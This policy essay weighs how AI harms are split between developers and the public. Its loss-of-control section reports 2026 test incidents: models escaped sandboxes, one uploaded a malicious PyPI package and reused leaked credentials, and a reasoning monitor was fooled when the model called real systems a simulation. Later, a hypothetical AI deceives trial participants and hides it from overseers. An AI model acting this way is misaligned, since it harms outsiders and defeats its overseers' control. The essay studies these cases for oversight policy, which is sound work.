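A government can help more with this threat than with the others. Its agencies probably know more than any company about how foreign spies work. An inspector can check who can copy the weights and whether anyone would notice, so regulating security depends more on checking precautions than on predicting harm. Security rules also leave customers free to use the product as before, so the public loses few benefits. Some of the same precautions help against loss of control, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists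 weight security among the company's ways of blocking a misbehaving model.

The harm from a theft fades as the thief's own models catch up. Suppose a stolen model would add $970 million a year to the public's expected losses from attacks, as in the earlier blackout example, and the thief would otherwise have needed seven months to build its equal. Over those seven months, the theft would add about $570 million in expected losses. An inspection programme that cost $50 million a year and halved the annual chance of theft would pay for itself if thieves would otherwise succeed more than about once every six years. A stolen copy could also do more damage than the original, because the thief can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw it.

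There is less public evidence about the likelihood of theft than about that of any other threat. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a government that discovers a theft may keep it secret. A developer can also take months to notice a problem, as Anthropic did with the gap in its biological filter, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A regulator would need classified briefings to make even a rough estimate of the probability.

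### Loss of control

A developer has lost control of an AI system if the system acts against the developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it or does not notice in time. In the worst case, nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages. A smaller incident might be simpler for a court than an ordinary cyberattack, because no criminal stands between the developer and the harm, but the victims would still have to trace the harm to a particular model.

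The most concrete evidence comes from accidents during testing. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

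All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in hacking exercises from the same outside supplier. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, a model called Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

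Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they explained away signs that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. Its researchers re-ran the Mythos 5 incident from several points with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

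This kind of behaviour can also occur without a configuration error. In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic found no sign in its own four incidents that a model had goals beyond its task, worked with other models or tried to hide what it was doing. In the exercises, the models were also instructed to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its products. The incidents are good evidence that a capable model may harm strangers while pursuing a task, but they don't show that models are trying to escape human control.

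The incidents also cast doubt on how much developers know about their own models. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, from January. It later searched about 481 million and found no others as serious. The company's pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the problem was. A monitoring system that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the situation as a simulation and the monitor treated that as true.

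METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

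The models' limited abilities will offer less reassurance as the models improve, and AI that can do AI research might speed up that improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such research. For a related study, Anthropic gave METR extensive confidential data. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers. That is a fair commercial reason, but the redactions leave the public unable to check METR's reasoning.

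A regulator with legal access to such data could check it but might not know how to interpret it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of this risk "nascent" and notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Regulating this threat would therefore mean paying for research as well as inspections.

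### Developers that hold back on their own

Developers sometimes restrict a dangerous model when no law requires it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software, rather than putting it on general sale. Amodei counts this delay and Anthropic's strict biological filters among several steps that helped safety and cost the company a lot of money. Mowshowitz agrees that the steps were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Cotra notes that after the break-ins, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

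If developers take such precautions unprompted, the models of liability understate their care, and a regulator might do more good elsewhere. Delaying a release can be profitable even for a company that cares only about money. Suppose that holding back a model for nine weeks costs a developer 5% of its revenue over that period. At Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026, it would lose about $580 million in revenue and perhaps $290 million in profit. If the delay cut the chance of a $200 billion grid attack by one percentage point, it would reduce the expected harm to society by $2 billion. The earlier estimates put the developer's private cost from such an attack at $1.3 billion to $164 billion, so its own expected saving would be between $13 million and $1.6 billion. The company would therefore gain from the delay under the high estimate but lose money under the low one, even though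 the public would benefit in both cases.

Competition discourages developers from delaying a release. CSIS notes that other leading companies have announced models with similar hacking abilities, so customers and attackers could turn to a rival. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

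Nathan Calvin, a critic to whom Amodei was replying, points out that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards only if its models are among the best, so even its safety strategy requires it to keep up with rivals. A public rule covering every frontier developer would reduce this pressure within one country, because no domestic rival could gain by skipping the precaution. Glasswing shows that limited release is workable, but not that developers would keep a model restricted for as long as the public needed.

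### Harm to the public or whatever a government wants

Officials can stretch the national security label beyond dangers to the public to cover anything that obstructs the officials themselves. The two can be hard to tell apart, as a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

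In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

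Comparing costs helps because officials must describe an incident, list who would suffer and estimate what the developer would pay. Suppose a developer altered a model during a military operation, and soldiers or civilians died as a result. The victims would have had no say in the contract, and the developer might pay little, so they would bear far more of the cost than the developer. This may be the majority's concern. But any developer that can update its models could do the same, whatever terms it asks for. A rule aimed at this harm would cover all the military's AI suppliers, and might require them to hand over a version that they could not change remotely.

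A supplier's refusal to permit certain uses is different, because the Pentagon is a party to the deal. It can offer more money, change the terms or buy from someone else. If officials argue that a weaker military endangers the whole public, they should count only the difference between Anthropic's model and the next best one, which in the spring of 2026 was about four months of progress on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. They should also count any harm that the disputed uses would do to outsiders, such as innocent people under surveillance. Officials would still have to make a political judgment about how to value privacy against military advantage, which this comparison cannot settle.

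The label can also weaken safety rules. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations invoke an arms race with China to justify rushing AI into military systems and critical infrastructure, under lower safety standards than engineers have long applied there. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. He also thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide which to accept.

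An unreliable targeting system that killed civilians would have a large cost gap even if its buyer called it vital to national security, so the cost test supports Khlaaf and Myers West on this point. They also treat existential risk from AI as speculative and would presumably give loss of control a low priority. The break-ins of 2026 make milder forms of loss of control harder to dismiss, though they provide little evidence about the risk of extinction.

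### A "national security case" for each model

Regulators have too few facts about most of the threats. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a US Senate subcommittee after the break-ins that it is critical for policymakers to have reliable information about what people have actually observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a legal duty to supply such information. Its models are the American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, where the worst accidents could kill thousands of people within months.

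Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a developer would have to write a *national security case*, a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger, with evidence for each claim. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security expertise find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. Ortega defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the case. If such a person exploited a flaw with the model's help, the developer would have to report the incident, even if it caused no damage.

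The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response and demand access to the model and the relevant documents to find the cause. It could then require all relevant developers, not only the one that reported, to improve their safety and security.

That last power would help where liability works badly, because a company that learns from its own accident has little reason to share the lesson with its rivals. The agency could also combine a developer's report with classified intelligence that it could never show a court. Developers of less capable models would face little extra work, because the duties apply only to frontier systems.

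The plan has some gaps, as the 2026 break-ins showed. Ortega limits it to models already available to the public, but Anthropic's incidents happened during pre-release tests, and one involved a model for internal research. Ortega notes that national security cases could in principle cover internal use as well, and the break-ins are a strong reason to include it. The 24-hour deadline is another weakness because it starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so Anthropic could have complied in August by promptly reporting a break-in from January. The law would also need to make developers keep records and search them.

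A developer might also write claims so vague that no event could weaken them. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which already resembles a national security case, makes eight main claims. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and it is hard to say how serious a break-in would have to be to weaken a claim like that. Cotra observes that companies do not usually make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or disprove.

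The agency could specify some of the claims itself. For hacking, it could require a developer to state how often its model completes an attack on a particular simulated network, and treat any rate above the stated one as an incident. It could do something similar for biology with laboratory trials, though these take months and need far more participants than Hong and colleagues had. Nobody yet has a reliable test for loss of control, so there the agency would do better to require reports of specific events, such as a model entering a system without permission, whatever the developer had claimed.

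## Other AI harms put to the same test

A regulator can apply the same four questions, about payment, lawsuits, knowledge and running costs, to everyday harms from AI. A large developer could pay for most of these harms, so how much of the cost falls on the public depends mainly on whether anyone can make the developer pay.

### Unreliable products

When a chatbot gives bad advice, the first person harmed is its user. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medication keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

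A large developer could pay the damages for such a death. At the official US value of $14.2 million per death, a hundred deaths would come to $1.4 billion, slightly less than Anthropic paid to settle its copyright case. Families who suffer a serious loss have reason to sue, and users with smaller losses can cancel. The developer knows better than any official how often its model makes mistakes, and courts have work to do only when a mistake causes harm. All four answers favour liability, so the gap is usually small when the people harmed are customers who notice the mistake.

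The gap is larger when the loss passes to someone else. Noam Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans*, a law review article on large-scale AI risks, gives the example of tools that write code. If a tool adds a security flaw, the programmer gets worse software, but the people who later run it suffer most, and they have never dealt with the tool's developer. A court may blame the programmer for failing to check the code. Each person's loss may also be too small to justify a lawsuit, even if the total is more than any one company or insurer could pay.

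### Children who use chatbots

Parents have sued chatbot companies over suicides, self-harm and sexual conversations with minors. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's review of court records. The only substantive ruling Moen found was in a case about a 14-year-old Florida boy, whose mother sued Character Technologies (the maker of the Character.AI companion app), its founders and Google.

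In May 2025 the judge let most of the mother's claims proceed. She held that the app counts as a product for claims about defects such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expresses. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties settled before a trial could test either point. The terms are not in the court record, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the harm the companies paid for, or whether Google paid a share.

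Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that high costs, possible liability from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators had contributed to its cash shortage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It is looking for a buyer, and Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to its intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

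The bankruptcy could support either view of the gap. Lawsuits may have contributed to it, which should worry the owners of similar companies. But a family that now files a claim over an old injury may have to compete with many other creditors for the proceeds of the sale.

OpenAI has far more money, and it now faces lawsuits from state governments as well as families. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state can pay for a longer lawsuit than a bereaved family can, so these suits could raise OpenAI's private cost even if no family wins.

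It will be difficult to prove that a chatbot harmed a young person's mental health. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, point out that many things affect a young person's mental health, and that the companies often hold the only records of how people use their products. A regulator could demand those records more easily than a parent could. California and New York have already passed safety laws for companion chatbots. The size of the gap is disputed. It could be modest if the pending suits succeed, and large if judges treat a chatbot's words as protected speech or cannot trace the harm to the chatbot.

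### Discrimination by automated decisions

Businesses use automated systems to help decide whom to hire and who gets credit. A person who is wrongly refused bears the loss and may never learn of the mistake. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count the effort people spend detecting and appealing such decisions as part of the cost.

Suppose a bank's system wrongly refuses loans to 10,000 people a year and each loses $3,000, or $30 million in total. If one in a hundred finds out, sues and recovers the full amount, the bank pays $300,000, and the developer that sold it the system may pay nothing. The bank also loses some profit when it turns away a reliable borrower, but an employer that rejects a good applicant can often hire someone just as good and lose almost nothing.

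The harm that AI adds depends on what the system replaced. Curl and Rozenshtein note that human decision-makers are biased too. The system adds $6 million of harm a year if the bank's loan officers would have wrongly refused 8,000 people, but prevents $6 million a year if they would have wrongly refused 12,000.

A regulator could examine thousands of decisions together and find a pattern that no single applicant could see. It would first have to choose a measure of fairness, and researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of which conflict. Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, but when Curl and Rozenshtein wrote in March 2026, the state had postponed it until at least June. The gap is disputed because, although victims seldom recover their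 losses, nobody knows how often AI has made decisions less fair.

### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Someone who sends money to a scammer who uses a cloned voice usually bears the loss, unless a bank refunds it. The scammer is hard to find, and the victim rarely knows which model produced the voice, so the developer pays almost nothing. Banks see the losses and the developer sees the requests, but neither sees the whole scam. A rule strict enough to stop most scams might also block honest uses, such as giving a synthetic voice to a patient who has lost their own.

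Nearly every US state prohibits sexual deepfakes made without consent, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove them once notified. These laws put some of the burden on the people who make the images and the platforms that carry them. The person in the picture still bears most of the harm, and a developer that does not run a platform may bear none of it.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak without the subjects' consent. An earlier example treated a single fake image that costs a stranger $200 as too small to matter. At $200 an image, Grok's output would cause $1.3 million of harm an hour, or $32 million a day at that rate. A rule against such images would also impose little burden, because a developer can block many of the requests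 and the public would lose few useful pictures. For both fraud and deepfakes, the gap is large in total, although it may be small for each victim.

### Damage to public information

Harms outside national security can also have a large gap. Damage to public information, for example, is spread across so many people that hardly anyone has a reason to sue. Suppose AI-written articles about a nonexistent tax rebate waste $5 worth of time for each of 30 million readers. The total is $150 million, but no reader would go to court over $5. The developer could easily afford the full amount but will probably never have to pay any of it. The gap is large here because nobody claims the money, whereas in a pandemic it is large partly because the damage would exceed what any developer owns.

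Other people also spend money checking what AI has written. Kolt recounts that Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers from ChatGPT because they were often wrong and arrived too quickly to check individually. Gomez and colleagues describe a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that deliberately planted false stories for AI developers to collect as training data. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. People who expect fakes may also dismiss genuine evidence, which Curl and Rozenshtein call the "liar's dividend".

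A class action can sometimes combine small claims. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from billions of pictures on the internet, agreed to a $50 million settlement. State privacy laws defined the wrong, and the database showed whose pictures Clearview had taken. A reader misled by an article can rarely show which model wrote it or how much harm the mistake caused. State attorneys general can sue without finding individual victims, and the October suits accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting its product as "trustworthy and reliable". But that claim concerns what the company said about ChatGPT, not the false articles that people write with it.

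A regulator would have trouble closing this gap, because it would need to decide what is false. Federal courts have blocked election-deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, reasoning that the laws could suppress parody and satire. Another California law avoids judging truth by requiring developers to provide tools that mark AI-generated content and record its origin. A regulator can check these tools more easily than it can check the truth of millions of articles, but the tools do not help when a reader ignores the label or a forger removes it.

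### Job loss

Workers who lose their jobs to AI bear most of the cost at first, and taxpayers bear some of it through unemployment benefits and lower tax receipts. The four questions are less useful here because a company that lawfully replaces staff with software usually owes them little more than their contracts require, and its AI supplier owes them nothing, even if it could afford to pay.

Officials have no obvious advantage in knowledge either. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that AI's abilities have advanced quickly and unevenly, so policymakers struggle to identify which professions are most at risk. As of March 2026, most US states had done no more than set up advisory groups. Tennessee has given musicians rights over AI copies of their voices, and Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike over the threat to their work. Organised workers can negotiate as Coase suggested, unlike millions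 of electricity customers. Faivre and Cen write that replacing labour is "not itself an externality", although its wider effects may include some, so the gap between developers' costs and the public's is disputed.

### The harms side by side

The table compares these harms with a grid attack that does $200 billion of damage.

| Harm | Could the developer pay? | Would victims sue and win? | Who knows most? | Which is cheaper to run? | Who pays now? | Cost gap |
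|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable products | Usually | Often, if they notice the mistake | Developer | Courts | Users, sometimes the developer | Small for customers, larger for others |
| Harm to children | OpenAI could; Character Technologies may not | Many sue, but no court has yet found a company liable | Developer | Courts for individual cases, rules for age checks | Families, and companies through settlements | Disputed |
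| Discrimination | Usually | Rarely, because few find out | Developer and the business using the system | Rules, if officials can agree on a measure | People wrongly refused | Disputed |
| Fraud and sexual deepfakes | Usually | Rarely against the developer | Developer, banks and platforms | Rules for deepfakes, unclear for fraud | People cheated or depicted | Large in total |
| Damage to public information | Usually | Almost never | Nobody | Labelling rules, though they do only part of the job | Readers and people who check facts | Large but unmeasured |
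| Job loss | Rarely relevant | Usually no claim | Nobody | Neither; taxes and benefits fit better | Workers and taxpayers | Disputed |
| AI-assisted attack on a power grid | Mostly | They would struggle to win | Developer, grid operator and intelligence agencies | Rules, given the size of the loss | People and businesses without power | Large |

### Damage that builds up slowly

Critics could object that comparing single incidents misses harm that builds up from millions of minor events, and Gomez and colleagues provide evidence for this. They designed criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then tested them on ten documented cases, varying details to see when the result would change.

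An assessor works through eight criteria in order. The first three are whether AI helped cause the incident, whether the incident is within scope, and whether it belongs on a short list of cases to escalate immediately, such as help with a biological weapon or the theft of model weights. The assessor then looks for earlier incidents with the same cause and rates the harm on a five-level scale. The last three criteria are whether the incident crosses borders, whether it does permanent damage abroad, and whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness. Finally, the assessor escalates the case, issues a milder alert or discards it.

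Five of the ten cases led to escalation, two led to an alert, and the researchers discarded the other three. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events. For example, a state-backed group's use of Anthropic's coding tool for espionage triggered immediate escalation.

Cumulative harm was much harder to classify. The Grok deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbots led to escalation only after the researchers grouped many minor events and judged them as one. When they applied the scale's numerical definitions, neither case reached level 4, "severe", in any category. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those ratings. Since these cases needed level 4 to pass, their escalation seems to have depended more on the researchers' judgment than on the scale.

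Some laws have the same weakness. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that caused one death a week would cause 52 deaths a year, at a social cost of $738 million, without any single incident coming near the threshold. If the developer paid none of that cost, the yearly gap would exceed the $490 million in the earlier example of an engineered pandemic.

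The European Union's AI Act counts a single death as a serious incident, but somebody still has to connect the death to the AI system. How to count harm that one model spreads across many people is an unsolved problem, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

The best reply to this objection is to compare costs per year as well as per incident, as the earlier table did for voice-cloning scams. Gomez and colleagues suggest how a regulator could monitor such harms. Banks compare their fraud losses with a normal level and issue an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers could similarly agree on categories of psychological harm, continuously report harms in each category, and alert the regulator to unusual increases.

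OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them would have been unwell anyway, so the figure does not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. But if the share doubled within three months, a regulator would have good reason to investigate.

This method could miss harm that was already common when monitoring began, because it bases its tolerance on that starting level and so treats it as normal. It also depends on developers, who hold most of the data and have little reason to report it. Sidhu and colleagues therefore also want reports from users and other outsiders. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

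Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases and designed the criteria themselves, and other assessors might have judged the cases differently. Their results show how a threshold can fail, but not how often real laws will miss serious harm.

### Rights and unequal burdens

A comparison of costs can give the wrong answer even if every number is correct. Suppose a hiring system saves employers $50 million a year and costs disabled applicants $40 million by unfairly rejecting them. Most people would say the employers had no right to make that trade, even though the savings exceed the losses.

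Putting a price on harm can also hide who suffers. Losing $3,000 might be a nuisance for a wealthy loan applicant but cause a poor one to lose their home. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that severity scales involve similar value judgments, since they rank death, distress and loss of dignity against one another. They warn that thresholds favour harms that are easy to count over harms that are diffuse or fall mainly on marginalised groups. Faivre and Cen also think that discrimination and loss of privacy may be poor candidates for a tax, and note that a company may treat any tax as a fee for carrying on as before.

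Supporters of the principle can reply that it is meant for choosing where a regulator with few staff should look first, not for setting what companies may lawfully do. Governments can require every company to respect certain rights, whatever the result of the cost comparison, and leave courts and equality agencies to enforce them. The regulator can also publish who bears each harm, and give more weight to harm to children or people who are already ill, as Gomez and colleagues propose.

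I find this reply persuasive only if the other bodies have the money and skill to do their part.

 

Curl and Rozenshtein point out that seeking compensation is slow, expensive and uncertain for victims, and hardest on those least equipped for it. If a government moved all its AI experts to national security, a rejected applicant might still have a right but find nobody able to help them use it.

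### Losses that are also gains

Economists could object that job loss does not belong on a list of social costs, because much of what workers lose goes to someone else. Suppose a company replaces 100 workers, who each cost it $60,000 a year including payroll taxes, with an AI system that does the same work for $2 million a year. The $6 million a year that the workers and the government lose is offset by the $6 million the company saves. The net cost to society is therefore the $2 million for the system, minus the value of whatever the workers go on to produce elsewhere.

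If the workers spend six months unemployed and then find jobs in which they each produce $50,000 a year, they produce $2.5 million in the first year. Society is then $500,000 better off that year and $3 million better off in each later year. If none of them ever works again, society is $2 million a year worse off. A regulator that counted the full $6 million in lost pay as a social cost would be wrong in both cases.

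The objection is valid but incomplete, because some costs do not cancel out. Unemployment can damage people's health, and retraining takes time and money. Faivre and Cen add that AI may make the same skills less valuable in many occupations at once, which would make it harder for displaced workers to switch occupations. They also cite Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that layoffs reduce spending at other businesses and that the company making the layoffs ignores this loss.

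Even when society gains overall, the workers in the example together lose most of a year's pay, and a government may want to help them. An AI regulator is poorly placed to do that. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes could discourage harmful activity, share AI's gains and pay for oversight, but each design they consider for job loss has a flaw. A payroll tax on AI would require measuring a machine's "pay". A tax on profits would also fall on companies that had replaced nobody, and a tax on buying access to AI models could encourage companies to build their own.

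### When a small gap is still worth acting on

Competition protects customers only if they can tell a good product from a bad one. Suppose one tax chatbot costs $20 and makes a mistake for 5% of its users, while another costs $25 and makes a mistake for 1%. If each mistake costs the user $200, the average total cost is $30 for the first and $27 for the second. Customers who cannot see the error rates will buy the first because its price is lower.

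No outsider loses anything, and no single mistake costs more than $200, so this problem would rank near the bottom of a list of incidents. But if a public body spent $1 million testing both products and published the results, and 10 million customers switched, those customers would save a total of $30 million a year. Kolt describes a similar problem with tools that write code. Programmers may be unable to judge how secure the code is, so they will not pay more for a safer tool.

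Prevention can also be worthwhile when a company would pay in full for the harm it causes. Curl and Rozenshtein consider prevention more valuable when harm is hard or impossible to reverse, and a settlement cannot bring back a child who has died. A simple age check might therefore be justified even if every family could sue and win.

A government can also act cheaply if a regulator already understands the problem. In the earlier comparison of four harms, faulty hospital software had a far smaller gap than a pandemic, but regulating it avoided the most harm per dollar. A medical regulator that already inspects hospital equipment would not need to learn how hospitals work before it checked their AI.

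Ohio's utility regulator did something similar with the cost of powering AI. Electricity companies may build capacity for data centres that then use less than expected, and recover the cost from households. The regulator now requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Critics say the rule has flaws, but the regulator could write it without knowing how an AI model works.

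## Checking whether courts or insurers could close the gap

A large cost gap shows that a developer has too little reason to prevent a harm, but a regulator may not be the best remedy. A legislature could instead make the developer bear more of the cost. In Shavell's model, it can do this in two ways, by raising the chance that victims sue and win or by raising the amount the developer is able to pay. A regulator should therefore estimate both the gap under today's law and the gap that would remain after the best liability and insurance reforms a legislature might realistically pass.

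### Strict liability

Strict liability raises the chance of payment by making lawsuits easier to win. The model bill that Tsalidis presents for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would apply it to developers of general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would cover only catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm could come from a single event or add up over any 12 months, so a chatbot that caused two deaths a week would reach the threshold within a year.

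A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its model had acted on its own, and it could not use contracts to pass the cost to smaller firms. If it published a model's weights, it would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving modified copies. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the whole award from any developer able to pay.

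Victims would still have to show which model caused the harm. Even if they were certain to win, the developer in the earlier catastrophe example would spend less than a quarter of the ideal amount on care, because it could not lose more than it owned.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts cannot make a developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or stops the courts from working. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Courts would award them when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

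In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

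The $2 billion covers the whole risk only if a lawsuit like this follows every such deployment. If a near miss happened in one in five deployments, the award would have to be $10 billion.

The developer in the earlier catastrophe example had $100 billion in assets and spent nothing to reduce a 1% chance of a $1,000 billion disaster, although ideal care would have cost about $1.5 billion. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a near miss, however much the developer spends, and that the victims of a near miss always win in court. If the developer took no care, it would owe $50 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, because the award would have to cover $10 billion of expected harm but could be collected only one time in five. Ideal care would reduce the award to $2.5 billion and the developer's expected payment from $10 billion to $500 million, so the developer would spend the $1.5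 billion.

Now suppose that near misses happen only 1% of the time. The right award against a careless developer would be $1,000 billion, ten times what it owns. Ideal care would save the developer less than $1 billion in expected losses, so it would go back to spending nothing on care. Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if such "warning shots" are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect them to be.

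Developers might also learn to prevent small failures without reducing the larger danger. Weil's remedy, which he explained on the AXRP podcast, is to attach the heaviest punitive damages to small harms whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Harm from an AI system deceiving its overseer would probably qualify, but harm from a system miscalculating a drug dose would not.

American law is a serious obstacle to large punitive damages. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before awarding them and are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the compensation. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. State courts or legislatures could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness, but limits on the ratio come partly from the US Constitution.

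Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries' estimates would vary so much that they would give engineers little guidance, and that a developer might do better to invest in lawyers than in safety. Weil replies that juries need not be accurate as long as they are not biased in one direction. That is true only if the developer can pay every award. Suppose a developer has $100 billion and should owe $80 billion. If half of all juries awarded nothing and the other half awarded $160 billion, the average award would be correct, but the developer would pay only $50 billion on average.

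### Whether liability should come first

Weil set out the proposal in January 2024. That May, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argued that liability should be "subsidiary" to regulation. A person whose bank password is stolen with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and most settle before a court clarifies the law. A rule would bind developers whatever they believed about the danger, but liability's deterrent effect depends on those beliefs, and the company most eager to release a model may be the one that most underestimates its risks.

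Van der Merwe and colleagues still support liability, both as a stopgap and alongside regulation. Many separate courts are harder for an industry to influence than one agency, and the threat of a lawsuit can push companies to do more than the rules require.

Weil answered in August 2024 that a legislature could settle the liability rules in advance, so developers would not have to wait for judges. Compulsory insurance would involve a more cautious party, the insurer, in an overconfident company's decisions. Regulators have to estimate the same risks as juries, but before anyone has seen how the system fails. Weil's most important argument is that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so a regulator cannot simply prescribe the right precautions. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for new ones.

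This argument is strong for harms that a developer could pay for. For larger harms, its strength depends on whether near-miss damages or insurance would work. Weil also concedes that liability does little about election interference, foreign developers or attacks by hostile states, and would use other policies for those problems.

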